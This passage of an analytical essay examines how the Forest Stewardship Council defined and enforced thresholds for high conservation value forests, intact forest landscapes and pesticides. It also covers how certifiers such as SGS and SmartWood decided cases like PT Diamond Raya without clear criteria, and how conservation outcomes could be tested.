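Managers of "high conservation value forests" now had to maintain or enhance the attributes that define such forests, and to consider every decision about them in light of the precautionary principle. Criterion 9.1 required an assessment, suited to the scale and intensity of the forestry, to determine whether the attributes were present. Criterion 9.2 required the consultation that accompanies certification to focus on the attributes and the options for maintaining them. Criterion 9.3 required the management plan to include specific measures to maintain or enhance the attributes, and its public summary to describe those measures. Criterion 9.4 required annual monitoring of the measures' effectiveness.

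All four depend on the attributes, which the FSC defined only in its glossary. The table paraphrases that definition, quotes the terms that need a threshold, and adds some questions an assessor would have had to answer.

| Attribute in the 1999 definition | Terms that need a threshold | Questions left to the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Concentrations of biodiversity, such as endangered species | "significant" | How many species, or what share of a population? |
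| (a) Large landscape-level forests with viable populations of most native species | "significant", "large", "viable", "most" | How many hectares? How many jaguars? |
| (b) Rare, threatened or endangered ecosystems | "rare", "threatened" | How much of this type of forest is left, and within what borders? |
| (c) Basic services of nature in critical situations, such as erosion control | "critical" | How steep is the slope, and how many people live below it? |
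| (d) Meeting the basic needs of local communities | "fundamental" | What share of their food comes from the forest? |
| (d) The traditional cultural identity of local communities | "critical" | Which places would the community be unable to give up? |

These terms determine only whether a forest has a value. The certifier also needed a threshold for deciding whether the manager was maintaining that value, but the criteria did not include one. The precautionary principle was little help at first, because the FSC did not define it until 2000. Under that definition, a manager who has information indicating a threat of severe or irreversible damage must act even if the science is incomplete, but someone still has to judge what counts as severe.

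Synnott nevertheless considers the new text a major step forward because it shifted the argument from broad categories such as "virgin forest" to the particular things that make a forest important. He concedes that it left plenty of room for conflicting interpretations, and that people could still argue that every tropical forest qualified. The working group knew that managers, certifiers and the people writing national standards would need guidance. The FSC put the rule into force without that guidance, and certifiers continued to grant certificates.

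### The advisory panel

Greenpeace and WWF-US paid for the first attempt at guidance. In June 1999 the FSC announced an advisory panel of forest scientists from Brazil, Canada, Sweden and the United States. The panel began work in early 2000, a year after the rule took effect, by asking certifiers and national groups what problems they had encountered. It met in California that August, circulated a report for comment, and issued a revised version in March 2001.

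According to Synnott, the reports gave excellent advice on finding high conservation values, including indicators, but much of it was imprecise. One passage introduced a list of features whose presence "may suggest that the forest is a HCVF" (a high conservation value forest). If a campaigner had insisted that one of these features was decisive and the forest's manager had replied that it was only suggestive, the certifier would have had no way to show that either was wrong.

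A larger gap was that the panel had concentrated on finding the values and supplied no indicators that would let a certifier confidently verify compliance with the four criteria. For example, a certifier might use the report to conclude that a valley held an important concentration of rare birds, but could not tell from it whether leaving a tenth of the valley unlogged would maintain that concentration.

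The panel intended to write a third and final version, but it never appeared, and the work ended after the panel's coordinator resigned. Synnott mentions no scientific obstacle, so the project may have depended too much on one person.

### The toolkit

ProForest, a consultancy in Oxford, took up the problem almost at once. Ruth Nussbaum wrote a proposal there in April 2001, and a first draft was in general circulation by December. Synnott was one of its three authors, so his praise of the result may not be impartial. Jennings, Nussbaum and colleagues published the first full edition, *The High Conservation Value Forest Toolkit*, in 2003 with support from WWF and the furniture company IKEA.

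The toolkit separates the definition into six numbered values by splitting attributes (a) and (d) in two, as the table above does. It gives an example of each: threatened birds in a Kenyan mountain forest, a Central American rainforest with healthy populations of jaguars and harpy eagles, a regionally rare swamp forest in Australia, trees that hold back avalanches above an Alpine town, hunting grounds that feed Cambodian villagers, and sacred burial grounds in Canada. The split matters because the six values need different kinds of evidence, from a biologist's count of eagles to an account of what a burial ground means, which only the people who bury their dead there can give.

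They also applied the term "high conservation value forest" to the area of forest that needs appropriate management to keep the value. This might be an entire forest, if endangered animals range throughout it, or only a strip of trees along the stream that supplies a village. Synnott explains that one small value is enough for Principle 9 to apply, but that the extra duties affect only the parts of the forest and the aspects of management relevant to that value.

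*Defining High Conservation Values at a national level*, the toolkit's second part, is for working groups that have to make the six definitions usable in one country. A group first decides which features of its forests matter and what parameter to measure for each, then sets a threshold. One example turns "concentrations of biodiversity values" into criteria, most of which a manager or auditor can check: intact coastal forest of at least 1,000 hectares, with forest-interior conditions and at least two key species from a list of threatened species.

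Much of the work consists of finding out what other people have already done. The toolkit distinguishes four kinds of information, which for soil erosion might look like this:

1. Data: surveys of soils and slopes.
2. Classification: a scale of erosion risk from very low to very high.
3. Assessment: a map of where each class of risk occurs.
4. Prioritisation: a list of the forests that have to stay standing to prevent extensive erosion.

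Only the fourth kind identifies high conservation values. A group with a good list can adopt it, but a group with only a map must work out its own priorities. The toolkit recommends relying on earlier studies wherever possible, because specialists have probably contributed more to them than the group could, and because forest managers may already accept the results.

The toolkit presents the choice of threshold as a value judgement. Landslides become gradually more likely as slopes get steeper, and there is no objective reason to call a 33% risk over the next 50 years high and a 32% risk moderate. The group still has to set a threshold, which will leave important sites unprotected if it is too high and burden managers needlessly if it is too low. When somebody objects, the group can answer that it followed the right process to find the most widely acceptable position. The toolkit acknowledges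 that the outcome will depend on who is in the group, so it recommends including a range of views as well as technical expertise and practical experience.

This is a sensible way to agree on a criterion. To validate the criterion, someone would have to check whether the slopes the group protected are the ones that would otherwise have slid onto villages.

In many countries no such group existed. The toolkit suggested that a small technical team could write a provisional interpretation, as long as everyone understood that it lacked the status of a national standard. Where there was no provisional interpretation either, managers were to use the third part of the toolkit, which helped them interpret words like "significant" for their own forests with specialists' help. Certifiers were to draw up interim standards, so a certifier could end up applying criteria it had written. Two certifiers in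 the same region might well write different criteria.

By November 2005, almost seven years after the rule took effect, the FSC had neither endorsed a version of the toolkit nor issued its own guidance for certifiers, according to Synnott.

### Objections from outside certification

The toolkit spread well beyond the FSC. By the end of 2003, companies that could not find enough certified timber were using it to avoid buying from the most important forests, and planners were using it to divide whole landscapes into zones. The World Rainforest Movement, a campaign group, set out four objections to this, drawing on the work of the Forest Peoples Programme. (Its account dates the start of the project to 2002, a year later than Synnott's.)

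Loggers might put more pressure on any forest that a map showed as lacking high conservation values. Planners working nationally could hardly consult each community, though the toolkit makes consultation essential for the values that concern local needs and culture. Buyers might overlook the FSC's other requirements, such as legal logging and respect for Indigenous peoples' rights, because the toolkit left these to the rest of the FSC's standard. Outside the FSC, nobody had to have the results independently verified.

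The World Rainforest Movement presents these as risks and names no forest where the damage had occurred. Its point about consultation is still hard to answer. For a burial ground or a hunting area, what the community says is the best available evidence that the value exists. A planner who leaves out the community has no indicator of that value, even with good satellite images.

Supporters of the approach founded the High Conservation Value Resource Network partly to deal with such problems. Its charter commits participants to peer review, public reporting and respect for customary rights. The Forest Peoples Programme joined the network's steering group, along with WWF, the World Bank and a paper company. ProForest ran the secretariat.

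### National frameworks

The FSC adopted the six categories in its own principles in 2012 and defined some of the terms that had caused trouble. It now counts a concentration of species as "significant" if an international agency, a national or regional authority, or a responsible national conservation organisation has designated it, or if the manager volunteers it. Auditors can look up a designation, which is much easier than judging significance themselves. But if no agency has surveyed a remarkable valley, its recognition depends on the manager. The definition of "critical" helps less, because it refers to a risk of "severe negative impacts" on communities, the environment or infrastructure without giving a figure.

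More detailed rules took effect 21 years after the 1999 principle, with FSC's *Guidance for Standard Development Groups* (2020). The groups that write national standards must now also write a national high conservation value framework. For each value, the framework lists what counts in that country, where to find the information, and how to protect and monitor the value. Forest managers must comply with the framework once the FSC has approved it as part of a national standard.

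FSC staff check that each framework specifies "measurable outcomes or thresholds of performance". They also look for subjective language, and the guidance advises against phrases such as "substantial", "appropriate to", "wherever possible" and "best available", although the frameworks themselves are built around Best Available Information. The FSC tries to make that term more specific by asking the groups to name the relevant databases, inventories and agencies.

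FSC's *High Conservation Value Guidance for Forest Managers* (2020) also advises managers applying the precautionary approach to treat any threat to a high conservation value as a threat of severe or irreversible damage. They no longer have to decide which threats are severe, but much more now depends on whether a feature counts as a high conservation value.

It is unclear how consistently the national groups have done this. At their General Assembly in Panama in October 2025, FSC members passed a motion on strengthening the identification, protection and monitoring of all six values (FSC 2025). Davies notes that its proposers had asked for more consistent requirements across countries and more openness in managers' and certifiers' reports. Outsiders cannot test whether the frameworks protect anything until they can see those reports.

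### A threshold set by vote

The second of the six values, large landscape-level forest, did get precise numbers. At the General Assembly in Seville in 2014, members voted to include intact forest landscapes in it. These are unbroken natural areas within the forest zone that show minimal signs of human economic activity, cover at least 50,000 hectares and are at least 10 kilometres wide. Researchers identify them from satellite images. According to published estimates, they covered 12.8 million square kilometres in 2000 and had shrunk by 919,000 square kilometres by 2013.

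The minimum of 50,000 hectares comes from a 2001 study of northern European Russia. The study reports relying heavily on expert opinion to choose it and recommends further work on the question. Mapmakers then applied the concept to the whole world. Davies cites later researchers who consider the minimum too small for conservation in boreal forests, though they doubt that Canada has enough areas of the size required.

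Motion 65, which members passed in Seville, required national standards to protect the "vast majorities" of these landscapes. Where no such standard was in use by the end of 2016, a default rule would require full protection of a core area covering at least 80% of the intact forest landscape within the certified forest. In its instructions for 2017, the FSC added that forestry must not shrink any such landscape below 50,000 hectares.

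The stricter of the two limits applies. If a certified forest contains an intact landscape of 60,000 hectares, the 80% rule alone would allow the manager to log 12,000 hectares. That would leave 48,000, which is below the 50,000-hectare minimum, so the manager can log only 10,000. Neither rule protects a neighbouring forest of 49,000 hectares, even if it is undisturbed, because it is too small to qualify as an intact forest landscape.

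National groups could choose another threshold. In 2020 the FSC told them that protecting the "vast majority", the phrase members everywhere had voted for, meant protecting more than 50%. In July 2025, Davies examined the standards for 44 countries with intact forest landscapes. Nineteen set the threshold at 80% and nine at 50%. Norway's was 100%, Guyana's 70% and French Guiana's 51%, while Russia's ranged from 30% to 80% depending on conditions. Six standards were too old to include a threshold.

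The members probably hadn't agreed on much in the first place. Many in tropical countries believed that intact forest landscapes were compatible with reduced-impact logging, in which crews try to limit the damage to the remaining forest. But under the definition, even fairly light timber harvesting can end a landscape's intact status. Several people Davies consulted were surprised, or even sorry, that the motion had passed. The members lacked a shared definition, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of aggressiveness.

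Consultants who studied four regions for the FSC estimated that 80% protection would cut employment by 27% in the Congo Basin but cause no job losses in Canada in the first ten years. The committee in charge regarded the economic results as a worst case, because the studies left out other sources of income. The potential benefit was also limited, because FSC-certified forests contained only 0.6% of the intact forest landscape area in Brazil, 1.4% in the Congo Basin, 2.3% in Russia and 7% in Canada.

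Members voted in 2022 to relax the rule temporarily. From January 2023, established certificate holders in Latin America and Central Africa could affect up to half of their intact forest landscapes if they had no feasible places left to log elsewhere. The FSC later extended this exception from December 2024 to June 2026 (*Interim rule regarding Intact Forest Landscapes extended until 30 June 2026*). Even so, in 2025 Assurance Services International, which oversees FSC certifiers, began to issue major nonconformities to certifiers that had let managers keep using logging plans that did not take the rule into account. Local FSC staff feared losing 1.5 to 2.5 million of Brazil's roughly 9.5 million certified hectares, and nearly all of the 3 million in the Republic of the Congo. The FSC's board responded with two more temporary exemptions.

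Davies found two main camps among the people consulted. The larger held that the threshold drives forests out of certification and into the hands of less careful managers, which is worse for the forests. The smaller held that the FSC had repeatedly weakened the threshold for commercial reasons and never applied it as members intended. In the terms of the previous section, the first camp complains of means-ends decoupling and the second of policy-practice decoupling. If the second camp is right, ten years of poor results are little evidence of whether 80% was a good threshold. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare what happened to intact forests that stayed under the rule and to similar ones whose owners gave up their certificates.

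The members voted again before anyone had settled the question. FSC's *Motion 45 2025* (2025) replaces fixed thresholds with "equitable, viable, context-sensitive and dynamic" forest management. Joeri Zwerts, a biologist at Utrecht University, proposed it, and members from the economic and social chambers seconded it. In Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*, Zwerts describes six months of discussions with Indigenous peoples, trade unions, governments and WWF, followed by lobbying and last-minute changes to win more votes. ATIBT, a tropical timber trade association whose members would have borne much of the cost of the old rule, welcomed the result in *FSC GA Motion 45 adopted* (2025). It argued that the old rule would have forced some companies to set aside more than half of their land, with doubtful environmental benefits.

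The new wording would probably not pass the FSC's own test for national frameworks, because an auditor would find it hard to justify failing a manager for not being dynamic enough. Its supporters want to judge managers by outcomes, such as whether wildlife survives, which is closer to what Principle 9 has always required. But an auditor would still need a threshold and a way to tell a real decline in forest elephants from a natural fluctuation or a counting error.

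The FSC was still working on this in April 2026, when it invited comments on two sets of interim rules (FSC, 2026). One set covered management and monitoring, including how to identify key ecological features, according to the FSC's office for Australia and New Zealand. FSC's *Enhanced HCV 2 management and monitoring of IFLs* contains the resulting requirements for Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of the Congo. It still provides for "revised protection thresholds", and the FSC plans a second version with more specific guidance. Elsewhere, the old numbers still apply for now, despite the vote against them. FSC's *Protection of Intact Forest Landscapes (IFLs)* (2026) explains that the exception for Latin America and Central Africa has expired, but the basic limit of 20% on the area that forestry may affect stays in force until the countries concerned complete their move to new standards.

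### Thresholds for pesticides

Pesticides were easier for the FSC. Its 1994 criteria banned the chemicals that the World Health Organization places in its two most hazardous classes, 1A and 1B. The rest of the wording was vague, and even "chlorinated hydrocarbon" meant different things in Europe and North America. This mattered little until certifiers began to assess large plantations in Ireland, New Zealand, South Africa and the United Kingdom. British foresters, for instance, used warfarin, a rat poison in class 1B.

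Synnott started on the guidance in 1999 by compiling lists of chemicals that national authorities had approved or banned. The FSC's American office then commissioned a report from specialists, who proposed a clear limit for each of the vague terms and identified many forestry chemicals that reliable studies had found to reach or exceed these limits. The FSC based its policy on their work. The policy set thresholds for toxicity, persistence in the environment and accumulation in living things, and listed the banned chemicals with the reason for each ban. Some members thought the limits too weak and others too strong, but most welcomed the clarity. The final version was approved in July 2002, after three years of work that cost very little and involved no formal working group.

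Foresters soon argued that they needed some of the banned chemicals in special situations. The FSC created a procedure for exceptions and allowed warfarin in the United Kingdom against grey squirrels, an introduced species that damages native trees. It also allowed three chemicals in Chilean forest camps to control rodents that carry the deadly hantavirus. In each case the applicant had to justify using a particular chemical under controlled conditions, and the general threshold did not change. The exemptions for intact forest landscapes, by contrast, changed the limit for whole regions.

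Synnott attributes the difference to pesticides having a technical core that specialists can define, whereas high conservation values affect almost every aspect of forestry, social values and politics. This explanation has some merit, though choosing a toxicity limit is as much a value judgement as choosing a slope angle. For pesticides, the FSC had published measurements made by people outside forestry, in units that nobody disputed. It could therefore argue about where to set the limit without also arguing about what it was measuring, and it could revise a chemical's status when new data appeared.

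Even these thresholds apply to the chemical, not the forest. A permitted herbicide can still kill the life in a stream if a worker rinses the tank there. The FSC's current criterion therefore has two rules. Managers may not use any pesticide that FSC policy prohibits, which an auditor can check against a list. They must also prevent, mitigate or repair damage from the pesticides they do use, which an auditor has to check by inspecting the stream itself.

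## How certifiers decided without criteria

By July 2002, the Swiss inspection company SGS and the American certifier SmartWood had issued 329 forest certificates with their local partners, more than 70% of the FSC's total. Certifiers were still waiting for the FSC's guidance on high conservation values. Where a criterion was vague or missing, SGS and SmartWood used their own judgement.

The most detailed account of how certifiers decided without criteria is *Trading in Credibility*, edited by Counsell and Loraas. The Rainforest Foundation, a charity that supports forest peoples and a critic of the FSC, published it in November 2002. Simon Counsell was a founder member of the FSC, according to Mongabay's *Simon Counsell responds to an interview from the forest certification group* (2008). The editors chose case studies that each seemed to reveal a fault and did not present them as typical,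 so their evidence can show what the FSC's system allowed, but not how often certifiers made bad decisions.

Kirby (2002), in *Sting's forest lobby attacks 'green' timber trade*, reported that the FSC welcomed the research but replied that many of the cases had "long been solved" and that some had led to major rule changes. WWF called the system the best available. Greenpeace accepted that the critics had identified some failings but still considered the FSC the only credible scheme.

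### What counts as a major failure

The FSC never required managers to satisfy every criterion completely. Under its rules, certifiers "will not insist on perfection", but "major failures in any individual principles will normally disqualify a candidate". Certification therefore depended on what counted as a major failure, which the FSC had not defined.

In a 1998 paper that Counsell and Loraas quote, the secretariat urged everyone in the organisation to think much harder about what a major failure meant under each principle. Certifiers were to answer that question openly in every decision, and the secretariat was to write detailed guidelines as soon as possible. Matthew Wenban-Smith remarked in the same paper that it sometimes seemed "more important who decides what is a major failure, than what the decision is".

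Counsell and Loraas report that the secretariat never wrote the guidelines. They examined the general standards of four certifiers and found that only Scientific Certification Systems (SCS), an American firm, explicitly listed thresholds for refusing a certificate.

In some regions, SmartWood had once automatically refused certification for what it called "fatal flaws". In 2001 it explained that it had dropped this rule because it was too rigid and had "the chilling effect of turning managers away from certification". It also said that trained assessors nearly always noticed such flaws anyway and made fixing them a precondition of the certificate.

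Counsell and Loraas see a commercial motive in SmartWood's concern that "fatal flaws" would discourage applicants, since managers who turn away pay no fees. These grounds for automatic refusal were useful if they deterred managers whose forests were in a terrible state, but SmartWood's concern was valid if they also deterred good managers. For example, automatic refusal for lack of a written management plan would exclude a village that had logged lightly for generations and never written anything down.

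The claim about trained assessors is easier to check, because if it is true, assessors should attach preconditions to serious problems. In 2000 SmartWood certified districts run by Perhutani, Java's state forestry company. It set 39 conditions, which the company could meet after certification, but in some districts it set no preconditions. Counsell and Loraas maintain that SmartWood already knew of massive illegality, serious land disputes and violence. At the first annual audits of two districts, the assessors concluded that Perhutani could not have met the conditions, because some of the problems were impossible to solve within a single district.

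SmartWood later suspended the certificate, and Richard Donovan, who had run the organisation, said this showed how stringent the process was. The suspension does show that a certifier can reverse its own judgement, but it also counts against the claim that assessors nearly always deal with a fatal flaw before they certify.

A certifier may issue a certificate despite a failing it classifies as major. APSN (2025) reports on IFP, an Indonesian company that cleared 3,176 hectares of natural forest in 2022 and 2023 after promising to end deforestation. Its auditor, Mutu International, working under a different scheme from the FSC's, classified the clearance as major non-conformities but found the company compliant. Mutu explained that the land deforested after 2010 lay outside the certified area, and that it had told the company to stop clearing and prepare a restoration plan. Even when the rule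 about damage is clear, an auditor has considerable discretion if it can accept a boundary that excludes the damage.

### One criterion, three tests

Criterion 3.1 of the FSC's rules at the time looks fairly definite. It requires that indigenous peoples control forest management on their lands unless they delegate control with free and informed consent. Counsell and Loraas compared the instructions that three certifiers derived from this criterion.

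The table summarises these instructions and applies them to an invented case. A company is logging land that an Indigenous village claims. The village has not consented, but few villagers see the logging as a major threat. The company has taken steps to protect the villagers' hunting grounds and has set up a panel to settle disputes.

| Certifier | What the assessor looks for | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
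| Soil Association | Maps of all claims, and no forestry on claimed land without clear evidence of free and informed consent | Fail |
| SmartWood | Indigenous groups do not see forestry as a major threat to their resources or tenure, and the company acts to reduce threats | Pass |
| SCS | The company provides for customary rights "if such rights duly exist", balances local uses against logging, and has a way to resolve disputes | Pass |

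Only the Soil Association, a British certifier, kept the idea of consent. SCS dealt with the criterion mainly in a section on public use that also covered hikers and campers.

SmartWood's test would not always be more lenient. The Soil Association looked at whether people had agreed to the logging, while SmartWood looked at whether they felt threatened by it. If the villagers had agreed because they needed the money but still regarded the logging as a major threat to their land, the company might pass the Soil Association's test and fail SmartWood's.

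Counsell and Loraas conclude from the documents that the three systems would probably produce quite different results. They did not send the three certifiers to the same forest, which would have been a proper check of reliability. A conscientious SmartWood assessor might have insisted on consent whatever the guidelines required. Still, a buyer who saw the FSC's logo could not tell which of these tests the forest had passed.

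In its 1998 paper the FSC explained why it had tolerated such variety. Some certifiers' standards were older than its own principles, it wanted to leave certifiers free to develop the best possible system, and it did not want to disrupt systems better established than its own. But from January 1999 it required every certifier to arrange its standard under the ten principles and show that a manager had met each of them. SmartWood did not change its system until 2001, and SCS's standard still had a different structure when Counsell and Loraas wrote.

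The requirement to look at each principle separately matters because a total can hide a low score on one of them. One certifier awarded points and set the pass mark at 80. If five questions carry equal weight, a company that scores 95 on four of them and 20 on the fifth averages exactly 80. In the Brazilian state of Pará, this certifier issued certificates after scoring every relevant category either 80 or 81. Counsell and Loraas suspect that assessors could manipulate the system. The Pará scores are what one would expect if assessors first decided to pass a company and then filled in the numbers, but a couple of certificates are not enough to show that they did.

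FSC's *Principles and Criteria for Forest Stewardship* (2002) left such differences to national and local standards, which many countries still lacked.

### PT Diamond Raya

In April 2001, SGS issued PT Diamond Raya Timber what Forest Trends describes as the first FSC certificate for natural forest in Indonesia. The company's concession covered 90,956 hectares of Sumatra, mostly peat-swamp forest, and Sumatran tigers lived there. The Indonesian Ecolabelling Institute (LEI) had its own standard, and a September 2000 agreement required companies to pass both the LEI and FSC systems. Down to Earth's *Certification in Indonesia* explains that the two sides shared the fieldwork but made separate decisions. For the FSC decision, SGS had only the international principles and its own checklist.

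After two preliminary visits, an SGS team of eight assessed the concession over eight days in December 1999 and returned for four days in August 2000. In all, SGS issued 11 major and 17 minor corrective action requests. It closed eight of the major requests during the August visit, accepting the company's corrections as adequate. It later closed the other three or downgraded them to minor, and granted the certificate.

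SGS accepted that the concession was "definitely" high conservation value forest, but it had no test of whether the company was maintaining that value. SGS acknowledged this in its public summary, which Counsell and Loraas quote at length. Nobody had baseline data on the numbers of tigers or bears, and nobody had fully documented the plants. The company had no procedure for assessing environmental impacts before it started work in an area. It had set aside a few small areas totalling 820 hectares, or 0.9% of the concession.

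Counsell and Loraas regard 820 hectares of reserves as plainly inadequate. They may be right, but that depends on whether tigers tolerate careful logging. If they do, the size of the reserves hardly matters. If they don't, even a reserve ten times as large might be too small.

SGS replied to its critics in August 2001 that the company aimed to maintain and enhance tiger habitat and was making systematic progress, and that the number of tigers in the concession was increasing. The FSC later told the press that the concerns about tigers were "not upheld", because repeated audits had found evidence that tigers were moving into the area as a result of better management.

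These replies are hard to reconcile with the public summary. Without an earlier count, nobody could have measured an increase. The auditors may well have found more tracks or heard of more sightings, but tigers could also have been moving in because they were losing forest elsewhere. PT Diamond Raya's sister company had a permit to clear the natural forest next to the concession for oil palm. Someone would have had to count tigers inside and outside the concession for several years to tell the effect of good management from that of forest loss elsewhere. In November 2001, SGS found that PT Diamond Raya was recording wildlife along its railway and three one-kilometre lines, in a concession of more than 900 square kilometres. SGS asked for more sample plots and kept a minor request open.

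SGS had a stronger basis for its judgement on timber, because it had a calculation. The company needed trees to grow from 20 to 40 centimetres in diameter within 40 years. At the measured rate of 0.52 centimetres a year, a tree would reach 40.8 centimetres, but at 0.49 it would reach only 39.6. The rate came from five years of measurements, and Counsell and Loraas doubted whether it applied to the whole concession, to the species being felled, or to the following decades. SGS answered that a specialist from a university in Bogor had independently reviewed all the data and found the cutting levels safe.

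Counsell and Loraas acknowledge that this answer was substantive. But when SGS visited in November 2001, it found loggers taking 51.5 and 48.7 cubic metres per hectare in two blocks, against a planned average of 43. This does not prove overcutting, since other blocks may have been below the average, but SGS reported the figures without comment even though it had a planned figure to compare them with.

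Other charges concerned facts that SGS could have established without a better criterion. The Rainforest Foundation and WALHI, an Indonesian environmental network, complained to SGS in July 2001 after an independent investigation of the area.

| Charge | SGS's reply in August 2001 | What SGS found later |
|---|---|---|
| As many as 200 people were felling trees illegally and removing up to 27 tonnes a day | Four to six villagers were felling on a small scale with the company's permission | November 2001: illegal sawmills near the concession, and a new major request. March 2002: the mills had closed, and the company put the total loss at 915 cubic metres |
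| Villages disputed the concession's boundary | The disputes concerned a sister company's plantation outside the concession | November 2001: no clear evidence of a dispute, after discussions in one village |
| The company was behind on agreed payments to villages | SGS would check at its next visit | November 2001: the company had deposited 35.6%, and SGS issued a new major request. March 2002: SGS closed it after the company paid money into reserve accounts |
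| SGS had consulted villagers poorly | Assessors chose interviewees at random and could reasonably make some use of the company's own village forum | No further answer |

The two accounts of illegal logging are far apart. At 27 tonnes a day, loggers would have removed 915 cubic metres in about a month. The critics' figure is a maximum and the company had reasons to give a low estimate, so the actual amount may be anywhere between the two. SGS's assessors had not visited Bantaian, one of the villages most involved in both the felling and the boundary dispute. Counsell and Loraas add that SGS left two major requests open from November to March without suspending the certificate, although its own rules did not allow a certificate to stand with even one outstanding.

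Better criteria would have helped with the boundary. In October 2000 an expert panel working for LEI and SGS had reported that six western villages did not recognise it. Under criterion 2.3, disputes "of substantial magnitude" that involve "a significant number of interests" normally disqualify an applicant, so SGS would have had to decide whether six villages were a significant number.

The same problem affected the grading of failures. SGS had issued two minor requests over the lack of wildlife data and impact assessments. Counsell and Loraas argue that these failings together amounted to a general failure under the FSC's principle on environmental impact, and so called for a major request, which would have blocked the certificate. SGS replied that it had found partial compliance, so minor requests were appropriate. Because the FSC had no definition of a major failure, the decision was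 left to SGS, which had the authority to make it.

The certificate was still valid at the end of October 2002. The FSC's secretariat had written to the complainants that SGS seemed to have omitted a step in handling the complaint, but it largely repeated SGS's findings. The villagers got further through LEI. *Forest certification in Indonesia* (Jensen, 2007) recounts that the complaint went to LEI's independent appeals council and that a provincial forum monitored the case. The company eventually ceded a considerable amount of land to local villagers, which was a real achievement for certification, though a separate one from protecting tigers. Jensen notes that most such conflicts offer no guarantee of a result like this.

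*Sertifikat Lestari PT. Diamond Ray* (Maryudi, 2007) gives a more sympathetic account of the original decision. Indonesian forestry was so far from sustainable that nobody could expect full compliance, and in Maryudi's view the certifiers rewarded PT Diamond Raya's commitment to improve and hoped to interest other companies in certification. He cites Heiko Liedeker, then the FSC's executive director, who said people regarded the company as one of the country's more progressive concession holders, but that it had shortcomings. The plan may have backfired, because the certificate drew public attention to the company's faults, and Maryudi believes this discouraged other companies from applying.

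Rewarding the most promising company in a bad industry is a defensible policy. But buyers read on the FSC's label that the wood came from a forest that met the FSC's principles, not that the company was better than its neighbours and trying to improve.

Assessors in Indonesia turned some companies away. *Forest Certification in Indonesia* (Muhtaman and Prasetyo, 2004), a draft paper for a symposium at Yale, counts 14 forest units assessed since 1998. One passed both the LEI and FSC systems, and four failed altogether. Like any pass rate, these numbers cannot show whether the right unit passed.

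Indonesian groups had called for certification to stop until the country's laws protected Indigenous land rights. Certification continued, and FSC (2020) eventually set a national standard. SGS now bases its Indonesian audits on its 110-page checklist, *Forest Management Standard for Indonesia* (2021), which reflects the FSC standard.

### Who pays the certifier

A forest manager who wants a certificate chooses and pays the certifier. Counsell and Loraas believe this arrangement, combined with vague criteria, started a "race to the bottom".

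They argue, roughly, that a certifier that refuses an applicant loses years of annual audit fees, and perhaps other clients who hear about it. A certifier that passes a bad applicant risks a complaint, a sanction from the FSC and damage to its name. In their account, leniency is profitable if the fees are worth more than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss. Clear thresholds raise that chance, because anyone with the same evidence can see that the forest should have failed. If the standard only requires the manager to avoid "major failures", a lenient decision is much harder to expose, and applicants can look for the certifier with the most generous interpretation.

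There is some evidence of each step. The researchers Ronnie de Camino and Marielos Alfaro found in 1998 that some certifiers disparaged their competitors and even guaranteed certification in advance to win contracts. When SGS began issuing new corrective action requests after the complaint, PT Diamond Raya opened negotiations with another certifier. In March 2002, SCS announced that it would offer its own label alongside the FSC's. Its senior vice-president, Robert Hrubes, complained about the costs of the FSC's rules and said that clients' willingness to pay was "anything but robust".

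Applicants could also influence who assessed them. SCS accepted their input when choosing a team but made the final decision. When SCS assessed Fletcher Challenge Forestry in New Zealand, three of the four assessors worked for a research company that ran projects funded by Fletcher Challenge. Coillte, Ireland's state forestry company, rejected some of the assessors SGS proposed.

In February 2001 SGS refused Coillte a certificate and issued 10 major and nine minor requests, which suggests that it did not certify every company that paid. But by May it had closed the requests and granted the certificate. Counsell and Loraas find it inconceivable that Coillte had changed anything but its intentions in that time. A company can write a missing policy in three months but can do little about the condition of a forest, so the speed is suspicious only for requests about the forest itself.

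The FSC also let certifiers advise their clients, because forestry experts were scarce in many countries and managers valued the help. It recognised the danger that certifiers would end up judging the results of their own recommendations. A certifier that attaches dozens of conditions to a certificate is giving advice in any case. SmartWood's 1997 certificate for Mil Madeireira in Brazil came with 12 preconditions and 53 conditions, which together covered almost every part of the company's operations.

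This evidence doesn't measure how much payment changes decisions. An ecologist on a fixed salary might also have trusted PT Diamond Raya's promises, particularly if the alternative was to leave the forest to a worse company. To isolate the effect of payment, the FSC could have assigned certifiers to applicants at random, paid them from a common fund, and compared their decisions with those of certifiers whom applicants had chosen. The same question applies to AI evaluators who depend on developers for fees and access.

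The FSC was supposed to restrain certifiers by accrediting them. At the start of 2001, SGS had 50 unresolved corrective action requests from the FSC, which issued 17 more that year. The FSC explained that it had given SGS until 2002 to develop its system, and that SGS had since dealt with many of the requests. The FSC had the right to make unannounced inspections but had never made one. The only certifier whose accreditation it had ever suspended was Skal, a Dutch firm that had issued very few certificates. Counsell and Loraas point out that the FSC relied on its largest certifiers for growth, and that its contracts could make it liable for a certifier's lost earnings.

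They proposed that managers apply to the FSC and pay it directly. The FSC would appoint the assessors, make the decision, and define major failings for every criterion. This would have removed the competition between certifiers, but the FSC would still have had a reason to be lenient, because it wanted more certified forest. The FSC left decisions with certifiers. When Earthsight, an investigative organisation, recently asked why a certificate had remained in force, the FSC replied that certifiers, not the FSC, decide whether to grant, suspend or terminate one.

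Assurance Services International (ASI), which now oversees certifiers, investigated a complaint about SCS. It then sent its own assessors and a local expert to re-examine SCS's audits in the field for ten days in June and July 2025, according to its *FSC SCS Assessment Detail*. The main audit dated from November 2023, so a mistaken decision could have stood for more than a year and a half before anyone checked it in the field.

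## Whether certified forests are better conserved

ASI's assessors could check whether SCS had applied the FSC's rules correctly by re-examining its audits in the field, but they couldn't tell whether the rules work. Testing that requires comparing certificates with the state of the forests.

### What a fair comparison needs

A certified forest may be full of wildlife because it is far from any road, rather than because it is certified. To separate these effects, researchers need uncertified forests that are similar in whatever else affects trees and animals, and these can be hard to find. For example, Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, compared certified and uncertified forests in Mexico. The certified forests averaged about 19,000 hectares and the uncertified ones about 3,200. Communities owned 94% of the certified forests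 and 39% of the uncertified ones.

Researchers can match certified and uncertified forests on size and ownership, but they seldom have data on the manager's skill and attitude. Managers who already look after their forests have less to change before an audit, so they are more likely to apply. In Mexico, the organisations promoting certification deliberately approached the best-run forests first. A study that ignores this selection credits certification with work that managers had already done.

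The usual remedy is to measure how much each forest changes from before certification to after, and subtract the change in similar uncertified forests over the same years. This removes the effect of lasting differences between managers. It does not help if a company hires a better manager who improves the forest and applies for a certificate in the same year.

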